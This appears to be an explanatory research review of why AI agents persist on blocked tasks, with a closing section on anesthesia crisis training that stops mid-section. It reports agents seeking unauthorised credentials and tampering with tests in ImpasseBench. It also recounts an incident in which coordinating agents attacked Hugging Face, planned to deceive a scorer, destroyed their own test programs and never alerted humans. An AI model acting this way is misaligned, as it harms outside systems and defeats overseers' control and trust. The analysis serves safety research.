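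The 2,000 trials also make the finding look more general than it is. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60 percent, so about half of the trials or more must have given one of two exact answers. The trials were closer to repeated readings of a single prompt than to 2,000 separate decisions, and they are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a differently worded role.

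A role-played prompt can show that a description of someone's circumstances changes a model's choices, which matters to companies that give their agents detailed professional identities. But a model playing a character may just write what such a person would plausibly do. An agent working on a task has no details about stock options or a divorce in its context, only a record of its own attempts. Barkett and colleagues did not test whether such a record has the same effect. They also tested only o4-mini, which is much older than the agents described below.

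### Repairs that agents could not complete

Chen and colleagues measured persistence in agents with ImpasseBench, a benchmark published in October 2026. They started with 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve kinds of fault into the agents' environment. Six were lasting obstacles that only someone outside could remove, such as a full disk or source code the agent had no permission to change. Three prevented testing but not editing, and two cleared after a retry. In the remaining condition, the bug the agent had to fix was already gone.

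The agents had 80 steps, which was enough for normal work. When there was no fault, or only a temporary one, they finished 98.5 percent of runs within that limit. They could also stop at any time by declaring the task finished and marking the result as unverified, so agents that continued did so even though they had an honest way to stop.

In 98.6 percent of runs with a lasting obstacle, agents had enough evidence that they were blocked, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 calls on average. Only 20.3 percent of runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 34.0 percent used all 80 steps. Each model in the table completed 543 runs with a lasting obstacle. The second column gives each model's success rate on the same tasks without a fault.

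| Model | Solved without a fault | Calls after the evidence point | Used up the budget | Made an unsafe request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 3.3% |
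| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Coding ability does not explain which models stopped. The two GPT-5.6 models were the best at repairs and the two Qwen models were the worst, yet all four almost always ended their runs voluntarily. The models in between often continued to the limit. The eight models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which did best on the robot tasks in *LEAF*, so these rates may not apply to them.

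Some of the later calls were reasonable, since an agent may need a few more to confirm the problem or save useful work. Agents could also often still make the repair under one of the six obstacles, a missing software package that they could not install. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-Coder 30B solved at least 46 of 100 tasks with this obstacle, without outside help. But only 6 percent of the runs in the main experiment had a missing package, so these cases cannot explain an average of 38.9 further calls.

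### Unsafe requests

Chen and colleagues also searched the transcripts for requests that exceeded the agent's authority or corrupted the tests it had to pass. They found at least one in 166 of the 4,344 runs with a lasting obstacle, or 3.8 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 98 of the 166. In nearly all of these runs, the agent tried to obtain credentials it had no right to use, and five involved interference with the tests. The count includes refused requests, so it doesn't show how often damage occurred.

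In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair sqlparse, a Python library that processes database queries, but could not change the source code. In the detailed case record, the evidence point is at step 13. The agent made unsafe requests at steps 69 and 74 and reached its limit at step 80. It seems to have made these requests only after many other attempts had failed.

Other models made unsafe requests without a long series of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol made about a sixth as many calls after the evidence point as Haiku 4.5, but 22 of its runs contained an unsafe request, compared with three of Haiku's. For every thousand calls after the evidence point, Sol had about four runs with an unsafe request, Flash had three, and Haiku had 0.1. Sol and Flash therefore overstepped at similar rates, and Flash's higher total came largely from continuing for longer.

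A step limit would therefore help more with some models than with others. A limit of 60 steps would have ended the sqlparse run before any unsafe request, but a limit would do much less for Sol, whose runs were already short.

### Whether persistence caused the unsafe requests

In the runs with a lasting obstacle, every unsafe request came after the evidence point. Chen and colleagues conclude that persistence drives unsafe behavior, but the timing alone cannot establish this, because agents reached the evidence point early and took about five-sixths of their steps after it.

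This imbalance is only part of the explanation. If each of the 166 runs had made its unsafe request at a random step, about 25 would have done so before the evidence point, but none did. A simpler reason is that an agent has no use for someone else's password until it has been denied access. For three of the six obstacles, which account for more than half of the runs, the first clear error message was also the evidence point. An agent that sought a password immediately after that error would have been counted as making its request after sufficient evidence, even though it had not persisted at all.

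The tasks whose bug was already gone provide a better test. Agents often continued for a long time on these too, and in 167 of 812 runs they continued until the scaffold stopped them, but no run contained an unsafe request. Flash made unsafe requests in 18 percent of its runs with a lasting obstacle. At that rate, it would have made them in about 18 of its 98 runs here.

Long, unproductive work was therefore not enough to produce unsafe requests. The agent also needed an obstacle that an unsafe action might remove. A stolen password, for example, cannot help an agent fix a bug that no longer exists. When there is such an obstacle, persistence probably adds risk because it gives the agent more chances to overstep. Agents made fewer unsafe requests when they had a tool for asking a human for help, but their runs were also shorter, so this does not show whether they were less likely to make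 an unsafe request at any given step.

Researchers could separate these explanations by copying a run at the evidence point and continuing it many times. If unsafe requests became more likely with each failed attempt, persistence would be changing the agent's choices. If they stayed equally likely at each step, longer runs would contain more of them only because they have more steps.

### The Hugging Face break-in

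Chen and colleagues cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, as the most prominent recent case of agents going beyond their limits. They say such cases happen because agents have learned to complete tasks and keep trying even when further attempts no longer help. The most detailed independent evidence on this point is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts.

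OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some discovered they could exchange messages through a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

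The agent that started this board had concluded that its task was impossible because the test program discarded the output of the bug the agent was supposed to use, so it asked the others for ideas. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into the test programs. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. Hundreds of them then looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and some hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

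According to METR, OpenAI did not use such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Their mistaken belief was more an untested assumption than a case of fixation. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the agents had little chance to see evidence against the belief.

METR examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. A model assigned these labels and METR did not check them in detail, but they are consistent with METR's wider account of the incident.

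These findings support part of Chen and colleagues' explanation. METR also concludes that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But many of the agents believed their task was impossible and were no longer trying to complete it as instructed, only to get a passing score. An ImpasseBench agent that gets into a locked folder can still make the real repair, whereas the agents on the message board were trying to make a false result look genuine.

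An impossible task was also not enough to make an agent join the attack. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible one. Only about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. On the board, they found stolen credentials, working methods and requests from other agents. However, these 533 were not a random sample, because agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat.

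### Irreversible actions and ignored limits

The agents also escalated to actions they could not undo. Some agreed to shut down their own test programs, hoping that easier versions would load instead. If that didn't happen, they had no way to restore the originals and would almost certainly fail. Another agent tried to restart its own environment and never reported back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent, warned against repeating the test, and became more careful about forcing restarts. This was a sensible response to a bad result, but they continued the project without permission.

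This willingness to give up a run does not look like escalation of commitment. One agent still had a very large budget when others asked it to end its run for an experiment. It hesitated, then agreed because its own chance of success was probably already close to zero. An agent influenced by what it had already invested would have been more likely to continue. Agents often wrote that they wanted to help their peers, even when they expected no benefit for themselves.

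METR found that agents often recognized they were acting outside their assignment. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns rarely held agents back and seldom changed the overall course of the attack. One agent did refuse to join, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person.

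METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 percent of the attacking agents were instances of the same model. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so the account of the agents' motives may be too generous. Nearly all the other attackers were instances of an unreleased research model that METR could not test. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behavior, so its report cannot confirm that training agents to complete tasks was the cause.

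The agents' reasoning shows that a correct diagnosis does not always stop an agent from taking riskier actions. Many of them understood that their task was impossible and that the attack was out of bounds. Yet a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some decided that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one.

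## Finding the cause of an agent's repetition

An agent may repeat a failed action because the record of the failure makes it more likely to produce the same text, because it has not found out what went wrong, or because it has explained the evidence away. It may also repeat the action despite having the information that the action cannot work, or because it learned in training to keep going. These causes can produce similar transcripts, so to tell them apart, researchers usually have to change one thing in the agent's context and run it again from the same point.

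### Copying from the transcript

When a tool call fails, most scaffolds add the call and its error message to the context. The message should make the agent less likely to repeat the call, but the agent can now copy the call's text from the context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured both effects in six small models (0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters) acting as agents in a simulated office with twelve tools. In one task, the agent had to look up a contact, and the failed call named its argument "contact_name" where the tool expected "name". Gumaan used fixed rules to create the wrong calls, rather than collecting each model's own mistakes, so that every model could be tested on the same ones.

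A language model gives each token, a short piece of text, a probability based on what comes before it. The probability of a whole call is the product of its tokens' probabilities. That product is usually tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Natural logarithms are measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and a rise of 2.3 nats by about 10.

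Let $a$ be the failed call, $C$ the context before it, and $F$ the record of the call with its error message. The corrective gain is the fall in the call's log-probability once the context includes that record:

$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C+F)$$

If the record works as intended, $G$ is positive. A negative $G$ means that recording the failure made the same call more likely.

To separate copying from the meaning of the error message, Gumaan added a third context, $N$, which records the same call with a neutral reply such as "Call recorded". The difference between $C$ and $C+N$ comes from the call's text being present, and the difference between $C+N$ and $C+F$ comes from the error message:

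$$\text{copying} = \log P(a \mid C+N) - \log P(a \mid C)$$

$$\text{meaning} = \log P(a \mid C+F) - \log P(a \mid C+N)$$

$$G = -(\text{copying} + \text{meaning})$$

For SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, adding the call with a neutral reply raised the call's log-probability by 21.69 nats on average. Replacing the neutral reply with the real error message raised it by another 2.23 nats. The corrective gain is therefore $-(21.69+2.23) = -23.92$ nats, and copying accounts for 91 percent of it.

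A rise of 23.92 nats multiplies the call's probability by about 24 billion. The factor is large because the call is about 20 tokens long and was extremely unlikely beforehand. The rise averages 1.21 nats per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 3.4.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Corrective gain | Copying | Meaning | Repeat probability before and after | Exact repeats after |
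|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | −23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 | −18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | −13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 | −21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 | −12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | −13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

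The two terms do not quite add up to the total in the rows for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, presumably because the averages cover slightly different sets of calls.

Averaged over the six models, the repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. This is the failed call's share among four candidates, which also include the correct call and two other wrong ones. The model could also write something other than these four, so 0.54 is not the rate at which an agent repeats itself. The last column comes closer to that rate by showing how often the model would repeat the failed call exactly if it always chose the most likely next token. The average was 19 percent after the failure and zero before it, but two of the six models never repeated the call.

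The meaning term is positive in every row, so these error messages slightly encouraged repetition, perhaps because they named the tool and the argument again. In a second experiment, on short Python programs that failed their tests, the error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but copying increased it by much more. Gumaan also varied the error message for two of the models. Changing its length made no measurable difference, but quoting the failed call inside it raised the call's log-probability by a further 0.71 nats.

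### Whether larger models copy in the same way

These results can't be carried over to frontier models. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters and reports that the effect shrinks with size within model families, although SmolLM2 is the only family tested at several sizes. SmolLM2's gain goes from −23.92 to −18.62 to −13.91 as the model grows, and nearly all of the change is in the copying term. A line fitted through the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on this estimate.

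The test also required an immediate call with no reasoning before it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in their record of earlier answers. When the models answered without reasoning first, they made more new errors as more were planted, even those with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. Current agents also usually reason before they act, so copying may matter less for them.

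Earlier wrong answers can influence even strong models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 36 percent on average when the conversation already contained five wrong answers to the same coding problem. But nobody told the models that these answers were wrong, so the experiment does not show how they respond to a recorded failure.

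A record of a completed call can also prevent repetition. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 points from runs by Qwen3-8B and had the model choose its next action with or without the record of its last completed call. It repeated that call 3.3 percent of the time with the record and 48.8 percent without it. The model had chosen these calls itself and was likely to choose them again, and the record showed that they were done. The models in Gumaan's study would hardly ever have written the wrong calls themselves, so adding the text of those calls could raise the chance of repeating them much more.

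Losing the record of earlier actions is a separate cause of repetition. It is common in long runs because many scaffolds summarize the history to save space. When the history was summarized, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs in which it repeated a call and got an identical result at least once rose from 29.0 to 57.3 percent. The Gemini models that Chen, Singh and colleagues tested also repeated themselves more.

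If a model's probabilities are not public, researchers can test for copying by restarting the agent many times just after a failure. Some restarts keep the exact call and its error, others keep the call but give a neutral reply, and the rest describe the failed call without quoting it. If the agent repeats itself less only in the last group, copying is the likely cause. Copying is unlikely when the agent changes the details each time, as Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did on the blocked coding tasks in ImpasseBench.

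### Failure to find the true cause

Researchers can tell one fresh copy of the agent the cause of the problem, as in *LEAF*, and tell other copies only that the current explanation is wrong. If those other copies find the cause, the original agent could have diagnosed the problem but was not looking for another explanation. If copies succeed only when told the cause, they lacked a better idea, and the original may not have been fixated.

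Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied agents that repeated themselves while trying to solve a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has 20 moves to free one particular part, and must work out the dependencies by noting which parts move and which stay stuck.

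On a real lockbox, OpenAI's o1 model solved 8 of 10 trials with plain camera images and 8 of 10 with an exact list of positions. The solved trials took at most 11 moves with images and at most 15 with the list, although the model misread about 22 percent of moves from the images and 5 percent from the list. With ten trials each, the difference in speed could be chance.

Zenkri and Brock then tested the effect of errors directly in a simulation. GPT-4o received exact positions, but the simulator reversed the reported result of a move with a fixed probability, without changing the puzzle itself. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 23.3 percent of trials. At a 40 percent chance of reversal, it solved 2.85 times as many, or about 66 percent, and at higher rates its success fell again. The share of trials with a repeated sequence of at least three actions was about 80 percent with accurate reports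 and about 26 percent lower at the 40 percent reversal rate.

The noise probably helped by making the agent try different moves. When a part is stuck, accurate reports keep showing the same state, whereas a false report that it has moved gives the agent a reason to try another part. The noise is very unlikely to have improved the model's understanding of the puzzle, because at a 40 percent chance of reversal, a report is only 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong.

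The link between success and fewer loops is only a correlation, and success may cause part of it. A trial ends when the agent succeeds, so successful trials are shorter and have less room for repeated sequences. Researchers could test the explanation by keeping the reports accurate and occasionally replacing the agent's chosen move with a random one. If that helped as much as inaccurate reports did, variety would be enough to explain the benefit. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and each noise level had only 30 simulated trials.

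### Explaining anomalies away

Explaining away an anomaly is easier to spot in a transcript than the other causes, because the agent mentions the odd result. *LEAF* recorded many such cases. It is harder to tell whether the agent's earlier explanation distorted its reading of the result or the result was ambiguous.

One test is to give a fresh copy of the agent the same results, without the original agent's explanation, and ask what they imply. If the copy recognizes the problem, the explanation probably influenced how the original read the evidence, as a doctor's belief does in Morrison and colleagues' model. If the copy also finds the results normal, the underlying AI model may lack the knowledge to interpret them.

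Another test is to remove the agent's reason for dismissing evidence. In the invented database case, the load monitor showed an idle database, but the agent dismissed the reading as probably out of date. Researchers could rerun that step with a current timestamp on the reading. If the agent then drops the overload hypothesis, it had been relying on a real ambiguity. If it finds a new reason to dismiss the reading, that is much stronger evidence of fixation.

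### Not acting on what is known

Some agents have the relevant information and still choose an action that conflicts with it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a small grid world. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it received the full map but no record of its earlier moves. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

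The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activity where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They treated these estimates as the model's belief. They then inferred from its choices how much it valued each possible next state, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If $V(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ under the estimated belief, the belief-action gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

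$$R = \max_a V(a) - V(a_t)$$

Suppose that, given the agent's belief, moving up has an expected value of 1.2 and moving left has 0.9. If the agent moves left, the gap is 0.3. If it moves up, the gap is zero, even if the belief is wrong.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimated beliefs also became less precise. The probe identified the agent's exact position in 34.8 percent of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards, so the smaller gap does not seem to come from more precise beliefs about the map.

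These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because a gap can also appear when researchers misjudge what the model values. The model had four possible moves, and the inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of its choices before reasoning and 45.2 percent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the two sets of values separately, so the scales may differ.

More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model separately about the same map, it correctly answered that the chosen direction was blocked. The question may have prompted the model to use information it had not used when it acted, and three cases are too few to show how common this is.

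Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's choice developed by stopping it at many points in its reasoning and forcing an answer. The preferred action typically settled about halfway through. Before that, it changed six times per decision on average, but the changes rarely came with a corrected belief. In 682 changes of preferred action, the correctness of the model's answers about the map changed only 14 times.

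An agent's written reasoning can outweigh its current observation. When the researchers combined the map from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that fitted the substituted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally taken on that map. The influence of written reasoning may also help explain how agents dismiss anomalies.

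The experiment does not show fixation after a failure, because the model had no record of having failed. It could have repeated the same failed action without ignoring any feedback. To test an ordinary agent for a gap between what it knows and what it does, researchers can copy the run at the point where the evidence appears and ask the copy whether the planned action can work. If the copy correctly answers that it can't, but the original goes ahead anyway, they can add that answer to a second copy's context and let it continue. If the second copy changes course, the agent had the information available but was not using it, whereas if it still takes the action, that is stronger evidence of the gap.

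### Training that rewards completion

The researchers behind ImpasseBench suggest that agents persist too long because training rewards them for completing tasks. The incentive is easy to see. Suppose completion earns a reward of 1, a correct decision to stop earns $r$, further attempts succeed with probability $p$, and they cost $c$. Continuing has the higher expected reward when

$$p-c>r$$

If stopping earns nothing and extra steps cost almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success favors continuing.

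*Bench2Robust* (2026) includes a reward of this kind. The agent gets up to 1 for completing a task, with a deduction for long runs. For an unfinished task, it gets up to 0.3, depending on the share of required actions it performed, with no deduction for length. An agent that meets a permanent obstacle after doing half of the required actions therefore gets 0.15 whether it stops or makes fifty more varied calls. Repeating identical calls lowers the reward. The training also included unsolvable tasks and rules that called for stopping, so the results do not show the effect of this reward alone.

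Several experiments show that training can change an agent's persistence. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on transcripts of different lengths. On one easy task, the agent trained on medium-length transcripts succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds, while the agent trained on the longest transcripts succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23.1 rounds. On another task, the agent trained on the longest transcripts sometimes kept correcting a script that already worked, and in one failure it repeated the same wrong diagnosis for several rounds. This is the closest evidence for the hypothesis, but the samples are small, and the experiment varied the length of the transcripts, not the reward.

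*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that rewarding agents for asking a human well-chosen questions improved their requests for help on new tasks. Rewards can therefore change whether an agent seeks help, but this does not prove that a completion reward caused the earlier reluctance. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), training that made models continue after failed attempts increased their persistence, but standard reinforcement learning did not.

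Other results count against a simple version of the hypothesis. When Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer actions from more successful runs, the share of runs with a repeated call fell from 57.3 to 34.7 percent. That training discouraged useless repetition on tasks the agent could solve, so the result does not show what happens when the agent should stop. Agents also often stop too soon. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), whose agents act on behalf of patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs (71 percent) ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open.

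Instructions can produce persistence without any change in training. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) deliberately induces it by telling agents not to stop until the task is done and sending them back to work up to six times. Anyone comparing models has to hold such instructions fixed, because a persistent agent may simply be following its prompt.

Completion training is therefore a plausible cause of over-persistence, but nobody has isolated its effect. A good experiment would divide copies of one model into three groups. Two groups would train on the same mixture of solvable and impossible tasks, one rewarded only for completion and the other also rewarded for stopping correctly with evidence of the obstacle. The third group would get no further training. All the copies would use the same scaffold and instructions, and the researchers would repeat each kind of training several times to allow for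 chance.

They would then test every copy on new tasks, some with permanent obstacles and some with temporary faults that clear on retry. If the hypothesis is right, the completion-only group should make more calls after the evidence point than the untrained group, and the gap should widen as training continues. The group rewarded for stopping should not show this increase, but should still retry temporary faults. If the untrained model is as persistent as the completion-only group, the cause lies earlier in its training or in its instructions.

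### From pattern to likely cause

Several causes can act in the same run, so each pattern below suggests which test to try first and does not settle the cause.

| Pattern in the transcript | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the exact call while the failed call and its error are still in the context | Copying | Replace the call's text with a description |
| Repeats a call after the scaffold has summarized the history | Lost record | Put the record back |
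| Changes details but keeps the choice that causes the failure | True cause not found | Tell one copy the cause and another only that its explanation is wrong |
| Notes an odd result and gives an innocent reason for it | Explaining the anomaly away | Show a fresh copy the results without the explanation, or remove the excuse |
| States that an action cannot work, then takes it | Belief-action gap | Ask a copy whether the action can work, then add its answer to the context |
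| Keeps going on many different tasks after recognizing that they are blocked | Instructions to persist, or training that rewards completion | Remove the instructions first, then compare versions trained with different rewards |
| Still fails after learning the cause | Lack of skill | Give it a repair known to work |

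## What crisis training does for anesthesiologists

Anesthesiologists can't rerun a patient's emergency from the moment it went wrong, as researchers can with an agent, so they rehearse emergencies in a simulator and then review the recording. This training, called crisis resource management (CRM), improves teamwork in the simulator, and teams miss far fewer steps when they use checklists. The evidence that either helps a doctor give up a wrong diagnosis is much weaker.

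### From the cockpit to the operating room

Crew resource management (CRM) began in aviation, where it was first called cockpit resource management. According to *Crew Resource Management and its Applications in Medicine*, a chapter in a US government publication, the reason for CRM training is that technical training teaches pilots particular tasks but doesn't address the mistakes crews make when they communicate and make decisions in changing conditions. The chapter adds that CRM training may explain part of commercial aviation's improved safety record.

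Anesthesiologists, too, typically had no formal training in managing life-threatening crises, though they had to do so at a moment's notice (Howard, Gaba and colleagues, 1992, *Anesthesia crisis resource management training*). A team at Stanford University and the veterans' hospitals in Palo Alto developed a course in 1989 and 1990 and held it twice in the fall of 1990 (Gaba, 1995, *Simulator Training in Anesthesia Growing Rapidly*). Gaba, Fish and Howard published the syllabus as a textbook in 1994. That year, a new center in Boston began teaching the course, and 262 physicians attended its workshops in the first year.

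The Stanford course trained anesthesiologists separately from other professions. *Simulation-based training in anesthesia crisis resource management (ACRM)* (Gaba, Howard and colleagues, 2001) describes this as "training single-discipline crews to work in teams". A center in Toronto soon trained a nurse, a surgeon and up to three anesthesiologists together. Mixed sessions let nurses practice challenging a doctor, which they cannot do in a course for anesthesiologists alone.

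### A training session

Participants in the 1992 course first had lessons on decision making and human performance and got to know the simulator. They then spent two hours managing simulated cases and reviewed a videotape of their work.

Current sessions can be much shorter. *DAS Interprofessional Simulation Scenario* (Madden, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) scripts a 10-minute scenario and a 30-minute debriefing. The patient is a 52-year-old woman who needs a routine examination of her abdomen under anesthesia. Every attempt to pass a breathing tube fails, and her oxygen saturation falls to 94 percent. The team moves on to a supraglottic airway, a device that sits above the opening of the windpipe. The first one doesn't work but the second does, and her saturation returns to 100 percent. The team should normally wake her at this point, but an instructor playing the surgeon mentions that the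 hospital has already canceled her operation twice and asks whether they can go ahead.

The debriefing takes three times as long as the scenario because the recording shows what people did but not why. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, describe a style of debriefing in which the instructor points to an action and asks what the doctor was thinking at the time. This question is essential for identifying fixation, because a doctor who gives the same drug twice may have decided that the first dose was too small, or may not have considered anything else.

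Teams can also rehearse without a simulator. *Facilitator User Guide* (Madden, Kissling and colleagues, 2026) describes 15- to 20-minute drills with paper cutouts of the patient and equipment. Participants think aloud, and the instructor can pause at a decision or go back to let them try a different one.

### Checking the diagnosis again

Gaba's course teaches "constant reevaluation of the clinical situation". After treating a patient for one condition, a doctor should check whether the patient has improved as expected, and reconsider the diagnosis if not.

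Glenda Logsdail, who needed an emergency operation for appendicitis, died in 2020 after an anesthetist in Milton Keynes, England, put her breathing tube into her esophagus instead of her trachea without noticing. As her condition worsened, he diagnosed anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Cummings (2021), the coroner, writes in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that the anesthetist kept to this diagnosis although she did not improve with treatment, and that he did not go back to checking her airway, breathing and circulation in turn. Her heart stopped at 15:00. Another consultant placed a tube correctly at 15:11, but by then she had irreversible brain damage.

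The patient's failure to improve was evidence against anaphylaxis, but it wasn't conclusive, because a severe reaction can resist treatment. Re-evaluation works best when a treatment has a predictable effect within a known time. A doctor who gives up on each treatment before it can work may instead jump from one diagnosis to the next, which is called vagabonding.

### Ruling out the worst case

Ortega and Nasrullah advise doctors to rule out the worst-case scenario, which means deciding what to check first by how much harm each possible cause could do as well as how likely it is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that anaphylaxis is 80 percent likely and a misplaced tube only 5 percent. The doctor should still check the tube first, because the check takes seconds and a misplaced tube will kill the patient within minutes.

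The Royal College of Anaesthetists had campaigned for this check with the slogan "No Trace = Wrong Place". If the monitor shows no trace of exhaled carbon dioxide, the team should assume the tube is not in the trachea. The anesthetist did not know of the campaign, and Cummings found no evidence that anyone had looked for the trace while Logsdail's condition deteriorated.

A less urgent fault can also distract a team from the worst one. Biot, Sanoussi and Marechal (2024), in *Assessment of the Impact of Technical Incidents in Critical Situations*, gave ten teams a simulated infant with a blocked breathing tube. For five teams, chosen at random, they also disconnected the ventilator's oxygen supply. Those teams took a median of 223 seconds to remove the tube, compared with 94 seconds for the others. Biot and colleagues call this a fixation error, because the teams worked on the oxygen supply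 and pumped air by hand into the blocked tube without recognizing that the pumping did not help. But the oxygen supply did need to be reconnected, which accounts for some of the delay.

### Reading an aid aloud

A cognitive aid is a checklist, diagram or memory aid that reminds people of the next steps, so they don't have to recall everything under stress. The Difficult Airway Society's *Human Factors in Airway Management* (2026) suggests "call-out checklists". When someone reads a list aloud, the whole team hears every item, including any cause the leader has already dismissed.

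In Biot's study, five teams had a working oxygen supply, and two of them used the memory aid DOPES, which stands for dislodged tube, obstruction, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), equipment failure and stacking (air trapped in the lungs). Those two teams quickly found the blockage by passing a suction tube through the breathing tube. None of the teams with a disconnected supply used DOPES, although they needed it most and it lists obstruction before equipment failure.

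In *DAS 2025 Education Package*, Madden and Dua describe the Difficult Airway Society's new teaching materials as a move away from relying on static aids alone. Teams now rehearse the guideline's steps and phrases, and the anesthetist's assistant practices prompting. In Madden and colleagues' scenario, if nobody declares that intubation has failed, an instructor points to the guideline's diagram and asks, "Are we now moving to plan B?"

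### Help from someone with a fresh view

Calling for help early brings more hands and may bring a second opinion. That opinion is useful only if the newcomer forms their own view of the patient before adopting the team's. Ortega and Nasrullah therefore advise doctors not to bias colleagues with a conclusion they have already reached. Similarly, in a model handover in the Difficult Airway Society's *DAS 2025 AirDrills* (2026), the team tells an arriving senior doctor that they can oxygenate the patient but can't intubate, and what they have tried, without proposing a cause.

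In the Logsdail case, Cummings called the anesthetist's fixation "contagious". Several colleagues could see that Logsdail was turning blue, but his certainty kept them from seriously considering other causes, though he was mild mannered and did not dismiss anyone. The person who eventually found the misplaced tube was a newcomer, and she lost a minute or two because someone gave her an irrelevant task when she arrived. This supports the advice, but she was also a consultant anesthetist, and her expertise may have mattered more than her late arrival.

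Colleagues who notice a problem also need a way to raise it. The Difficult Airway Society's *DAS AirBite* (2026) teaches a sequence of increasingly direct phrases. A team member first expresses concern, then expresses discomfort, then calls the matter a safety issue, and finally tells the doctor to stop.

### A deliberate pause

Madden and colleagues place a "stop, think and communicate" moment right after the second supraglottic airway starts to work. Until then, the team follows rules because it has no time for anything else. Once the patient has enough oxygen, the team can weigh options such as waking her or trying to intubate through the device.

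The pause also guards against plan continuation bias, the tendency to carry on with the original plan despite failure and growing risk. The team came to operate, so when the oxygen reading is good, they may see the earlier trouble as a reason to hurry rather than to stop. But a pause is safe only while the patient is stable, because discussing options while the patient is without oxygen adds to the danger.

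### Limits on airway attempts

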